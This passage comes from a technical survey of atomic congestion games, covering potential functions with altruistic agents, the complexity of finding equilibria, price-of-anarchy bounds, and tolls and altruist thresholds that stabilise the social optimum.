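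(1 − β_i)·(½Δc + ½ΔD) + β_i·Δc = ½(1 + β_i)·[ Δc + (1 − β_i)/(1 + β_i)·ΔD ]

The expression in square brackets is the change in a single function of the state:

Ψ(S) = c(S) + Σ over agents i of (1 − β_i)/(1 + β_i)·D(S_i)

An agent therefore gains by moving exactly when the move lowers Ψ, so every sequence of improving moves ends at an equilibrium, as with Rosenthal's potential. For egoists, Ψ is twice Rosenthal's potential, and for altruists it is the social cost.

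To illustrate Ψ, suppose three of the four drivers are egoists and one is an altruist. The narrow road A has delay x, and the wide road B has delay 4. Each egoist adds 1 to Ψ by taking A or 4 by taking B, and the altruist adds nothing.

If two egoists are on A and the other two drivers are on B, the social cost is 12 and Ψ is 12 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 18. The egoist on B then moves to A, which raises the social cost to 13 but lowers Ψ to 16. If instead the altruist is on A with two egoists, the social cost is 13 and Ψ is 19. The altruist then moves to B, which lowers both by 1. Improving moves by egoists and altruists can change the social cost in opposite directions, but they always lower Ψ.

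The argument relies on a fixed relation between a user's own delay and its marginal delay. With affine delays ax + b, the marginal delay is twice the own delay minus the constant a + b. With the delay x², the difference between twice the own delay and the marginal delay depends on how many other users are present.

| Load including the new user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay x: own delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
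| Delay x: marginal delay | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Twice the own delay minus the marginal delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delay x²: own delay | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Delay x²: marginal delay | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| Twice the own delay minus the marginal delay | 1 | 1 | −1 | −5 |

Using a multiple other than two doesn't help, because only two makes the difference equal at loads 1 and 2, and two fails at load 3. The leftover term then depends on the other agents' choices, so it can't be part of a sum whose terms each depend on only one agent's strategy. The cycle on roads P and Q proves that that game has no potential, because a potential would have to fall with every move in the cycle and still return to its starting value.

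The affine result guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one is still PLS-hard in general, because games with only egoists are a special case. In matroid games with only egoists, improving moves end in polynomial time. Hoefer and Skopalik leave open whether this also holds with altruists.

The same method applies outside congestion games whenever the potential is a multiple of the social cost plus one term for each agent's own strategy. Hoefer and Skopalik use it for tasks that choose among machines, where each machine divides its time equally among its unfinished tasks. Tasks of length 1, 2 and 3 on one machine finish at times 3, 5 and 6, for a total of 14. If the machine ran them one at a time, shortest first, they would finish at times 1, 3 and 6, for a total of 10. The machine's part of the potential is this second total, which equals half the first total plus half the combined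 length of the tasks (7 + 3). A matching algorithm minimises the adjusted potential for any mix of altruism levels, so an equilibrium is easy to find.

### Agents with different weights

The affine result fails when players have different weights, as Hoefer and Skopalik show with an example. There are two identical roads, and the delay on each equals the total weight on it. The altruist has weight 5, and the egoists have weights 10, 1, 1 and 1. The heavy egoist avoids the altruist, and the light egoists avoid the heavy one. The heavy egoist is then alone with a delay of 10, and the other four share a road with a delay of 8 each, for a social cost of 42. The altruist now joins the heavy egoist, which reduces the social cost to 15 + 15 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 39. The heavy egoist then switches roads, the light ones move to join the altruist, and the cycle repeats.

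Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete on three identical roads. The proof uses a heavy egoist of weight W, an altruist of weight W/2, and lighter egoists whose weights sum to W. The heavy egoist stays with the altruist only if each of the other two roads carries at least W/2. The lighter egoists must therefore divide into two groups of equal weight, which is again the Partition problem.

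We can compute the optimum of the same games by sorting the agents by weight and trying every possible number of agents on each road. The social cost is the sum, over all agents, of the agent's weight times the number of agents on its road. For fixed numbers of agents on each road, we minimize this cost by putting the heaviest agents on the road with the fewest users, the next heaviest on the road with the next fewest, and so on. With three roads and n agents, there are only about n²/2 combinations of numbers to try. In the example with two roads, this method finds the state with social cost 39.

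An equilibrium always exists if the social cost is the sum of the agents' delays, each multiplied by the agent's weight. The potential and the social cost then differ only by terms that each depend on a single agent's choice, so the affine argument applies again.

### Four questions compared

The table lists results for the optimum and three equilibrium questions. Delays never fall as load increases, except in the first row, which allows any delays. The last column covers populations of egoists and altruists, and all agents have equal weight.

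| Game | Optimum | Any selfish equilibrium | Best selfish equilibrium | Equilibrium in a mixed population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel resources open to all, any delays | Easy | Easy | Easy | May not exist, easy to decide |
| Matroid games with different lists, weakly convex | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | Always exists |
| Parallel resources with different lists, delays never fall | NP-hard | Easy | NP-hard | NP-complete to decide |
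| Network with shared origin and destination, affine | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | Always exists |
| Same network, weakly convex | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard to decide |
| Same network, delays never fall | NP-hard | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard to decide |
| Network with different origins and destinations, affine | NP-hard | PLS-complete | NP-hard | Always exists |
| Same network, weakly convex | NP-hard | PLS-complete | NP-hard | NP-hard to decide |

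The optimum is easier than an equilibrium question in only three of the eight rows: matroid games with different lists, networks with a shared origin and destination and affine delays, and the same networks with weakly convex delays. In all three, it is easy to find some selfish equilibrium, but hard to choose among the equilibria or, for the networks with weakly convex delays, to decide whether a mixed population has one.

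In networks where agents have different origins and destinations, computing the social optimum is NP-hard, and finding any pure equilibrium is PLS-complete even with linear delays. Letting agents randomise doesn't make finding an equilibrium easy, since Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a mixed equilibrium in these networks is CLS-complete.

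## How far equilibria fall short of the optimum

A bound on the loss from selfish behaviour can be proved without knowing the equilibrium or the optimum, so it holds even in games where both are hard to compute. If every delay has the form ax + b, with a and b at least zero, the total delay is at most 2.5 times the optimum in the worst equilibrium and at most about 1.58 times the optimum in the best.

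### One inequality for every game

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games*, proved the bound of 5/2 for the worst equilibrium. Their proof compares any equilibrium with any optimum. Suppose a resource has z users in the equilibrium and y users in the optimum. An agent that switched alone from its equilibrium strategy to its optimal one would find at most z + 1 users on each resource there, including itself. It doesn't gain by switching, so its present delay is at most the sum of a(z + 1) + b over those resources. Adding up over all agents counts each resource y times:

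equilibrium cost ≤ Σ over resources of y·[a(z + 1) + b]

The right-hand side mixes the loads of the two states. An inequality that holds for all whole numbers y and z from zero upwards separates them:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)·y² + (1/3)·z²

To prove it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side, which leaves 5y² + z² − 3yz − 3y. This is never negative:

- For y = 0 it is z².
- For y = 1 it is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers.
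- For y ≥ 2 it is (z − 3y/2)² + (11y² − 12y)/4, and both parts are at least zero.

Multiplying the inequality by a and adding the constant terms gives

equilibrium cost ≤ (5/3)·(optimal cost) + (1/3)·(equilibrium cost)

Two thirds of the equilibrium cost is therefore at most five thirds of the optimal cost, and the ratio is at most 5/2.

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only once, to say that no agent gains by switching to its optimal strategy. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) turned this observation into a general method. For any two states S and T, consider the cost each agent would have if it alone switched from S to its strategy in T. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if these costs always add up to at most λ times the cost of T plus μ times the cost of S. The worst equilibrium then costs at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Here λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3.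 The same bound covers mixed and correlated equilibria, and the average cost of repeated play by agents with a no-regret rule. This wider coverage matters because agents may take exponentially long to reach a pure equilibrium.

### Three agents who pay 5 instead of 2

No smaller bound is possible. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias give a game with three agents and six resources, all with delay x. Each agent has a short and a long strategy:

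| Agent | Short strategy | Long strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | h1, g1 | h2, h3, g2 |
| 2 | h2, g2 | h1, h3, g3 |
| 3 | h3, g3 | h1, h2, g1 |

If all three agents play short, every resource has one user and each agent's cost is 2. If all three play long, each h resource has two users and each g resource has one, so each agent's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that switched to its short strategy would be the third user of an h resource and the second user of a g resource, so its cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5. All playing long is therefore an equilibrium, with a social cost of 15, compared with 6 when all play short. At these loads, y = 1 and z = 1 or 2, the inequality holds with equality.

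A road network with three origins and three destinations has the same ratio. With only two agents, the ratio is at most 2.

In symmetric games with n agents, the worst ratio of equilibrium to optimal delay is (5n − 2)/(2n + 1), which is 1.6 for two agents and about 2.48 for a hundred. An example for two agents has ten resources, each with delay x when x agents use it, and four strategies: {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}, {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 10} and {3, 4, 5, 8, 9, 10}. In the optimum, the agents play the two strategies with five resources, and each has a delay of 5. In the equilibrium, they play the two with six resources, so both use resources 5 and 10, and each has a delay of 8. Either agent would still have a delay of 8 after switching to a strategy with five resources.

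These ratios concern total delay, but a single agent can fare much worse. Suppose every resource has delay x when x agents use it. Agent 1 must use three resources, and each of six other agents can use either three private resources or one of agent 1's. If two others join agent 1 on each of its resources, agent 1 has a delay of 9 and the others have a delay of 3 each. The others would also have a delay of 3 on their private resources, so this is an equilibrium. The total delay is 27 against an optimum of 21, but the longest delay is 9 against 3. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that the ratio of longest delays can grow with the square root of the number of agents, and no faster.

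### The best equilibrium

The state of least potential is an equilibrium, and its loads satisfy a further inequality because its potential is no higher than the optimum's. Take every delay to be x, since the constants a and b carry through as before. The two conditions are

Σ z² ≤ Σ (yz + y), because no agent gains by switching
Σ z² ≤ Σ (y² + y − z), because the potential is at its minimum

Averaging them gives Σ z² ≤ Σ ½(y² + 2y + yz − z). For whole numbers y and z, each term on the right is at most (3/2)y² + (1/16)z², because the difference is z²/16 + z/2 if y = 0 and (y − 1 − z/4)² + y − 1 otherwise, and neither is negative. The cost of this equilibrium is therefore at most 3/2 of the optimal cost plus 1/16 of its own, so it is at most (3/2)/(15/16) = 1.6 times the optimal cost.

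*On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) gives this bound on the price of stability, along with examples that approach 1 + √3/3, or about 1.577. Giving the switching condition a weight of about 0.54 instead of one half lowers the bound to 1 + √3/3, so this is the exact price of stability. The worst examples are complicated and approach this value only as the number of agents grows.

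### Continuous traffic and steeper delays

When each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, a switch doesn't change any load, so z + 1 becomes z. The inequality needed is then simpler, yz ≤ y² + z²/4, and it holds for all real numbers because (y − z/2)² is never negative. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most the optimal cost plus a quarter of the equilibrium cost, so the ratio of the two is at most 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos first proved this bound. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, derive it by the same steps as the bound of 5/2. Four units of continuous traffic on the two roads attain the bound, with an equilibrium cost of 16 and an optimal cost of 12. Since all equilibria of continuous traffic cost the same, 4/3 is also the price of stability.

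The gap between the total delay at equilibrium and at the optimum can grow with the degree of the delay functions, and it grows much faster when agents cannot split their traffic than when traffic is continuous. The table gives the largest possible ratio of equilibrium to optimal total delay for polynomial delay functions with non-negative coefficients.

| Highest power of x in the delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
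| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst equilibrium, whole agents | 2.5 | 9.6 | 41.5 | 267.6 |
| Equilibrium, continuous traffic | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.90 | 2.15 |

The figures for whole agents come from an exact formula by Aland and colleagues. Roughgarden, in *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria*, writes that this ratio grows roughly as (p/ln p)^(p+1) for degree p. For continuous traffic the ratio is 1/(1 − k), with k = p/(p + 1)^(1 + 1/p). The difference again arises because a whole agent adds to the delay on a resource it joins, while a negligible driver adds almost nothing. If a resource has two users and delay x⁴, one more agent raises the delay from 16 to 81, which can deter agents from leaving a very bad state.

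### Altruism worsens the worst equilibrium and improves the best

Suppose delays are affine and every agent has the same altruism level r. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) credits Caragiannis and colleagues with a tight bound for the worst equilibrium, whose total delay is at most (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) times the optimum. The paper also proves that the total delay of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + r) times the optimum.

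| Altruism level r | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst equilibrium, exact ratio | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.8 | 2.91 | 3 |
| Best equilibrium, upper bound | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

The bound on the best equilibrium isn't exact at every level. At r = 0 it is 2, while the true value is 1.577.

*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich) gives three-agent games that attain the ratio for the worst equilibrium. They are the short-and-long game with delay (1 + r)x on the h resources, which is 2x for full altruists. If everyone plays long, each agent's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, compared with 3 in the optimum. An agent that switched to its short strategy would reduce its own delay by 1, to 6 + 2 = 8, but would raise the others' delays by 1 in total, so a full altruist has no reason to switch. An egoist does switch, and the other two can then switch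 in turn, cutting their delays from 9 to 5 and from 10 to 3, so three selfish moves lead from the altruists' equilibrium to the optimum.

The bound on the best equilibrium follows from the potential for a common altruism level r, (1 − r)Φ + rc, where Φ is Rosenthal's potential and c is the social cost. With affine delays, Φ is always between c/2 and c, so this potential is always between (1 + r)c/2 and c. A state that minimises the potential is an equilibrium, and its potential is at most that of an optimum. Its cost is therefore at most 2/(1 + r) times the optimal cost.

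To find an optimum using altruistic agents, one has to look for their best equilibrium, because the guarantee for an arbitrary equilibrium is worse with altruists than with egoists.

The effect is more extreme when agents share fixed costs. Suppose all n agents use a link with a fixed cost of F, and another link with a fixed cost of 1 would serve them equally well. An agent that switched alone would pay 1 instead of F/n, but would add 1 to the social cost because the others would still pay for the old link. At altruism level r, the agent stays as long as F is at most n/(1 − r). The worst equilibrium can therefore cost n/(1 − r) times the optimum, and Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot cost more. This ratio grows without bound as r approaches 1. The best equilibrium costs at most (1 − r)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + r times the optimum, and this bound falls to 1 as r approaches 1.

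### Where altruism helps even in the worst case

In symmetric singleton games with linear delays, by contrast, the bound of 4/(3 + r) given earlier falls as altruism increases. Chen and colleagues also consider populations in which a fraction q of the agents are full altruists and the rest are egoists, where the bound is (4 − 2q)/(3 − q). The bound is 1.2 if half the agents are full altruists, compared with about 1.14 if all of them are half altruistic.

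The improvement depends on agents not randomising. Chen and colleagues show that the worst mixed equilibrium of such games can have a social cost close to twice the optimum at every altruism level. For example, let n agents choose among n resources with delay x. If each agent picks a resource uniformly at random, all resources are equally good for any agent, however altruistic, so this is a mixed equilibrium. Each agent expects (n − 1)/n others on its resource, so the expected social cost is 2n − 1, compared with an optimum of n.

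For continuous traffic with linear delays and a common altruism level r, Chen and colleagues obtain a bound of 4/(3 + 2r − r²) in any network. The bound falls from 4/3 for egoists (r = 0) to about 1.07 at r = 0.5 and 1 at r = 1. For any weakly convex delays, it is 1/r.

Milchtaich traces the difference between these cases to the stability of the equilibria. He calls an equilibrium stable if moving the agents one by one to any nearby alternative harms them on average. If the equilibrium shifts continuously as altruism increases, the social cost falls when the equilibria are stable and rises when they are definitely unstable. In a game with a potential, the stable equilibria are the strict local minima of the potential.

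A short argument shows why minimising the potential matters. Write the potential at altruism level r as Φ + kc, after dividing by 1 − r, so that k = r/(1 − r) grows with r. Let S minimise it for k and T for a larger value m. Then

Φ(S) + k·c(S) ≤ Φ(T) + k·c(T)
Φ(T) + m·c(T) ≤ Φ(S) + m·c(S)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives (m − k)·c(T) ≤ (m − k)·c(S), so the social cost of T is at most that of S. This holds for any delays and for whole agents too. More altruism never raises the social cost of the state of least potential. It can do harm only by stabilising other states, such as the one where everybody plays long.

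Under mild conditions, the potential has only one local minimum when traffic is continuous, or when a few large agents can each split their traffic among several routes and delays are linear. Altruism then never raises the total cost. In Milchtaich's split-traffic example, three agents each ship one unit. When they are selfish, they send a tenth of their traffic on long detours, and the total cost is 9.69. The cost falls to the optimum of 9 when the level of altruism r reaches 1/3, and stays there as r increases further.

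### From hardness to loss

The difficulty of computing the optimum also limits how good equilibria can be. Suppose it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose optimal cost is at most C from games whose optimal cost is at least ρC. Roughgarden proves that, unless NP = coNP, the worst equilibrium in some games must then cost at least ρ times the optimum.

To see why, suppose instead that every equilibrium cost less than ρ times the optimum. Any one equilibrium would then show whether the optimum is at most C or at least ρC, because it would cost less than ρC in the first case and at least ρC in the second. Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and when the strategies are listed, it is quick to check that a given state is an equilibrium and to add up its cost. Both answers would therefore have short proofs. Because distinguishing the two cases is NP-hard, NP would equal coNP.

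With the approximation limits given earlier, the argument yields ratios of at least 2, 5, 15 and 52 for delays of degree 1 to 4. For ordinary egoists the true ratios are higher, and explicit examples give stronger bounds. But the argument applies to every way of setting the agents' costs, provided that an equilibrium always exists and is easy to recognise. With affine delays, no common altruism level and no tolls that a planner can compute efficiently will guarantee a ratio below 2. The taxes in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* guarantee ratios as close to 2 as desired.

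The argument doesn't apply to the best equilibrium. The best altruist equilibrium is always an optimum, but there is no known quick way to check that an equilibrium is the best one.

The two limits coincide in some other settings. For example, *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) finds that both are exactly 2 when software bids in auctions on behalf of advertisers.

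Economists often discard equilibria that depend on agents never making mistakes. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in which every agent plays each of its strategies with at least some small probability. In a proper equilibrium, mistakes that lower an agent's payoff more are also much less likely. Such refinements can remove all the loss relative to the optimum. If two agents each receive 1 when both choose option A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium but not a perfect one, because any chance that the other agent picks A makes A better.

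Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) extend Roughgarden's argument to perfect and proper equilibria in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*. Verifying a perfect equilibrium can be NP-hard in general, but they prove that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is a PLS problem, which is enough for the argument. Unless NP = coNP, the worst perfect or proper equilibrium therefore still reaches or comes arbitrarily close to the ratios 2, 5, 15 and 52.

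For affine delays, a small change to the short-and-long game gives a stronger result without any assumption. With delay x on every resource, the equilibrium in which each agent has a total delay of 5 isn't perfect, since a small chance that the others play short makes the short strategy strictly better. But if the g resources have delay 1.01x, each agent's total delay is 5.01 and would rise to 5.02 if that agent switched. Each agent still strictly prefers its strategy when the others' mistakes are unlikely enough, so this equilibrium is both perfect and proper. Its total delay is 5.01/2.01, or about 2.49, times the optimum.

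### Whether the worst cases are fragile

In the game where every resource has delay x, each agent's total delay is 5 whether it stays or switches. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove more generally that in any game that attains the largest possible ratio for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium strategy and its strategy in the optimum. This also holds with tolls that depend only on each resource's own delay function. They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare because they require fine-tuning, and that agents may avoid them by randomising among equally good strategies.

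Hill and colleagues measure how firmly agents prefer an equilibrium by its stability margin. This is the sum of the extra cost each agent would incur by switching alone to its strategy in the social optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. With a margin of s, the smoothness bound improves from λ/(1 − μ) to λ/(1 − μ + s), which is (5/3)/(2/3 + s) for affine delays. They also compute tighter bounds for some polynomial delays by linear programming, but the program's size grows exponentially with the number of agents.

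The short-and-long game shows how slowly the loss declines as the preference becomes firmer. Keep delay x on the h resources and make the g resources slower:

| Delay on g resources | x | 1.5x | 2x | 4x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent's cost in equilibrium | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Its cost after switching alone | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Its cost in the optimum | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Equilibrium divided by optimum | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.6 |

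Each of the four ratios equals the smoothness bound for its margin. With delay 2x, the total delay at equilibrium is twice the optimum, yet an agent that switched alone would increase its own delay by a sixth, so small mistakes or slightly different delays would not make it switch. Only the exact maximum ratio of 2.5 requires agents to be indifferent between staying and switching.

### Equilibria that are only approximately stable

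Christodoulou and colleagues extend the bounds to approximate equilibria, in which no agent's cost is more than 1 + ε times what it would be if that agent switched strategies. For affine delays and ε up to 1/3, including the factor 1 + ε in the proof of the 5/2 bound changes the bound to 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). The best approximate equilibrium costs at most (1 + √3)/(ε + √3) times the optimum. With ε = 0.1, the worst ratio rises to 2.89 and the bound on the best falls to 1.49.

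At ε = 1, the optimum itself is an approximate equilibrium. An optimum is an altruist equilibrium, so no agent can lower its marginal delay by switching. An agent's own delay is at most its marginal delay, and with affine delays its marginal delay is at most twice its own delay. Switching therefore cannot cut an agent's own delay by more than half.

For continuous traffic, all exact equilibria have the same cost, but approximate equilibria can have a different one. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* shows that in general networks with polynomial delays of degree p, a small tolerance ε can raise or lower the cost by a fraction of about √(pε). With linear delays, a tolerance of 1 percent can thus change total travel time by roughly 10 percent.

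In one example, one unit of traffic passes through ten stages in a row. Each stage has a road with delay x, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and a road with constant delay 1. In equilibrium, all drivers take the first road at every stage, and the trip takes 10. If a navigation app instead divides the drivers into ten equal groups and sends each group onto the constant road at a different stage, the other roads carry 0.9 units, and everyone's trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, which avoids the constant roads entirely, takes 9. Each driver's trip therefore takes about 1 percent longer than the fastest route, but 9 percent less time than in equilibrium.

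The effect is much smaller in series-parallel networks with short routes. If no route has more than h roads, total travel time can fall by a fraction of at most about hε and rise by a fraction of at most ε. On two parallel roads, a tolerance of 1 percent therefore changes it by at most about 1 percent. In some networks that aren't series-parallel, the change is of order √ε in both directions even though no route has more than three roads.

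## Making the computed optimum stable

Computing a social optimum does not bring it about when agents choose for themselves. In the example of four drivers and two roads, the optimum puts two drivers on each road, but either driver on B can save a minute by switching to A. To keep the drivers where they are, a planner can charge them for the delay they cause, persuade some to act altruistically, or take control of some of them.

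### Charging for the delay caused to others

When x agents use a resource, the marginal-cost toll for each of them is

τ(x) = (x − 1)·[d(x) − d(x − 1)]

The toll equals the part of the marginal delay that an egoist ignores, so an egoist who pays it makes the same choices as an altruist. The planner can return the revenue to the agents, so tolls don't count towards the social cost.

On road A, where the delay is x, the toll is x − 1. Road B has no toll. A third driver on A would now face a delay plus toll of 5 and prefer B. If only one driver were on A, a driver on B would switch to A, where the delay plus toll would be 3. The optimum, with two drivers on A, is therefore the only equilibrium.

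The planner needs to know only the delay function and current load of each resource, and doesn't need to track who travels where or compute the optimum. But it must use the toll formula for whole agents. Fotakis and Spirakis (2008), in *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*, give an example in which the continuous-traffic formula fails. Suppose two drivers choose between roads with delays x/2 and 1.1x. The optimum has one driver on each road, but without tolls both choose the first. The continuous formula multiplies the optimal load by the slope of the delay, which gives fixed tolls of 0.5 and 1.1. With both drivers on the first road, delay plus toll is 1.5 for each, and switching would raise it to 2.2, so they stay. The whole-agent toll on the second road is zero for a single user, so one driver can reduce the total to 1.1 by switching, and does.

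*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) notes that marginal-cost tolls cannot induce the optimum when people trade time for money at different rates.

A more serious weakness is that the optimum may be only one of several equilibria. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* gives an example with two drivers who start from different places and share a destination. Each road has a delay equal to the number of drivers on it. Each driver can take a direct road to the destination, or a detour that follows two other roads to the other driver's starting point and then that driver's direct road. Without tolls, both drive directly, for a total delay of 2. With marginal-cost tolls, both taking the detour is also an equilibrium, with a total delay of 6. Each driver then has a delay of 3 and pays no toll. A driver who switched to their own direct road would share it with the other driver, with a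 delay of 2 and a toll of 1, and so would gain nothing.

The drivers in this example are indifferent, but if the roads between the two starting points have delay 0.99x instead, each driver strictly prefers the detour, and the total delay is 5.96.

The ratio of 3 is the worst possible for affine delays, as it is for full altruists. However, *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* cites a result by Meir and Parkes that the equilibria under marginal-cost tolls are near-optimal when many agents share a fixed network.

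### Tolls designed for the worst equilibrium

In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, Paccagnan, Chandan, Ferguson and Marden look for the tolls that minimise the price of anarchy. They consider local tolls, where each resource's toll depends only on its own delay function and load.

Let b be the delay function of a resource and f(k) the delay plus toll with k users. Suppose x agents use the resource in both the equilibrium and the optimum, y use it only in the equilibrium, and z only in the optimum. A linear program chooses f to make ρ as large as possible, subject to

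(x + z)·b(x + z) − ρ·(x + y)·b(x + y) + y·f(x + y) − z·f(x + y + 1) ≥ 0

for all possible values of x, y and z. Adding up these inequalities over all resources turns the first term into the optimal cost and the second into ρ times the equilibrium cost. The last two terms add up to at most zero, because no agent gains by switching alone to its strategy in the optimum. The equilibrium therefore costs at most 1/ρ times the optimum, and the paper proves that no local toll can guarantee less.

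If the delay is a sum of simpler functions, the toll is the corresponding sum of their tolls. A planner can therefore solve one program for each power of x and store the answers. For the delay x, one solution gives a toll of about 1.01 with one user, 1.02 with two and 1.06 with three.

The table gives the price of anarchy for polynomial delays. Constant tolls don't vary with the load. Global tolls may use all the details of the game, and their ratios are the same as those the taxes described earlier achieve when used as an approximation algorithm.

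| Highest power of x in the delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal-cost tolls | 3 | 13 | 57.4 | 391 |
| No tolls | 2.5 | 9.6 | 41.5 | 267.6 |
| Best constant local tolls | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.4 | 89.4 |
| Best local tolls | 2.01 | 5.10 | 15.6 | 55.5 |
| Global tolls | 2 | 5 | 15 | 52 |

Constant tolls are simple to apply and work well when delays are low-degree polynomials. For example, the best constant toll for a delay of ax² + bx + c is 3a.

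Local tolls can't always eliminate bad equilibria, because resources with the same delay function have the same toll at the same load. Suppose four agents choose among five resources with delay x. Agents 1 and 2 share resource R, but agent 1 could use S1 instead and agent 2 could use S2. Agent 3 is on S1 and could use T1, and agent 4 is on S2 and could use T2. Any agent that moved would face the same load as before, so no local toll gives it a reason to move. The social cost is 6, compared with 4 at the optimum, where every agent has its own resource. A planner who knew the whole game could make every equilibrium optimal by charging 0.5 on R alone. In larger games where each agent chooses a single resource and all resources are identical, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal social cost can reach about 2.01 whatever the local toll.

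The best local tolls may destabilise an optimum that a planner has already computed. Fotakis and Spirakis show this for constant tolls, using an example with two drivers and two roads whose delays are x/2 and x. The optimum puts one driver on each road, for a total delay of 1.5. With the load-dependent tolls above, the driver on the slower road pays about 2.01 and would pay about 1.51 on the other, so it moves, and the total delay rises to 2. Marginal-cost tolls make the optimum the only equilibrium of this game, even though their worst-case guarantee is weaker.

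### Tolls calculated from the optimum

Fotakis and Spirakis start from the optimum and choose fixed tolls that equalise the cost of all the routes it uses. Their method applies to networks with one origin and one destination and delays that never fall as load increases:

1. Give each link its delay at the optimal load, and discard the links that the optimum doesn't use.
2. For every junction v, compute L(v), the length of the longest route to it from the origin.
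3. On each remaining link from u to v, charge L(v) − L(u) minus the link's delay. On the unused links, charge a prohibitive toll.

The tolls and delays on any used route add up to L at the destination. An agent that switched routes would find no smaller load on any link it used, so it couldn't lower its combined toll and delay. Once the optimum is known, the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the network. No agent pays more in tolls than the longest delay on any route made up of links that the optimum uses.

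In the earlier network with four agents, links s–u and w–t have delay x, s–w and u–t have delay 6, and u–w has no delay. The optimal loads are 3 on s–u and w–t, 1 on s–w and u–t, and 2 on u–w, for a total delay of 30. The longest routes to u, w and t have lengths 3, 6 and 9, so the only toll is 3, on u–w. Delay plus toll is then 9 on every route, and the optimum is stable.

The optimum isn't the only equilibrium, though. If two agents take each outer route, each has a delay of 8, and delay plus toll on the middle route would also be 8 for them. The total delay is 32, the same as without tolls. A toll of 2.5 on u–w would be better, because delay plus toll on the middle route would then be only 7.5 for those agents, and the optimum would be the only equilibrium.

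For series-parallel networks in which every delay strictly increases, Fotakis and Spirakis prove that their tolls make the optimal loads the only equilibrium loads. If an equilibrium had other loads, the network would contain two parallel parts, one more crowded than planned and the other with a whole route less crowded than planned. An agent in the first part would have a cost above the planned one and could reduce it to the planned cost or less by switching to the second, so the loads would not be an equilibrium.

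Both conditions matter. On the two roads, the method puts a toll of 2 on A. Having one driver on A and three on B is then also an equilibrium, because a driver who switched from B to A would still face a combined delay and toll of 4. The tie disappears if each driver on B adds even a hundredth of a minute to B's delay. In a network that isn't series-parallel, Fotakis and Spirakis find an equilibrium with a total delay of 104 under their tolls, against an optimum of 92, even though all delays are linear and increasing. They also cite a game by Caragiannis and colleagues, with agents who have different strategies, in which some equilibrium has a total delay at least 1.2 times the optimum under any fixed tolls.

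Even deciding whether tolls are necessary is hard. Fotakis and Spirakis consider two agents on a chain of paired links with a bypass, like the network in the Partition proof. They show that the optimum there is always an equilibrium without tolls, but it is NP-hard to decide whether there is another equilibrium with 6/5 of the optimal cost. In general networks, it is also NP-hard to find the smallest number of links to toll so that some optimum becomes an equilibrium.

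### How many altruists are enough?

A planner can try to persuade some of the agents to act as altruists instead of charging everyone. Hoefer and Skopalik define two thresholds. The optimal stability threshold is the smallest number of altruists needed for at least one equilibrium to be a social optimum. The optimal anarchy threshold is the smallest number needed for every equilibrium to be a social optimum.

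In the example of four drivers, both thresholds are two. With at most one altruist, at least one driver on B in the optimum is an egoist, who moves to A. With two altruists, the optimum is stable if both are on B, where they spend 4 minutes so that the egoists on A can arrive in 2. No other state is stable, because an altruist leaves A whenever three or more drivers are on it, and an egoist leaves B whenever two or fewer are on A.

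In symmetric singleton games, the planner can find both thresholds in polynomial time by running the dynamic program for mixed populations once for each possible number of altruists.

The second threshold may not exist, because even a population made up entirely of altruists can get stuck in a suboptimal equilibrium. In the earlier three-agent game, two altruists are enough to make the optimum stable, but no number of altruists rules out the equilibrium with a social cost of 108.

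When agents have different lists of resources, the planner must also decide whom to persuade. Given the optimal loads, Hoefer and Skopalik find the smallest group by solving a matching problem:

1. Create as many places on each resource as its optimal load.
2. Connect each agent to every place on the resources it may use.
3. Give a connection weight 0 if an egoist would be content there, meaning that no other resource on its list would have a lower delay after it joined. Otherwise, give it weight 1.
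4. Find an assignment of all agents to places with the smallest total weight.

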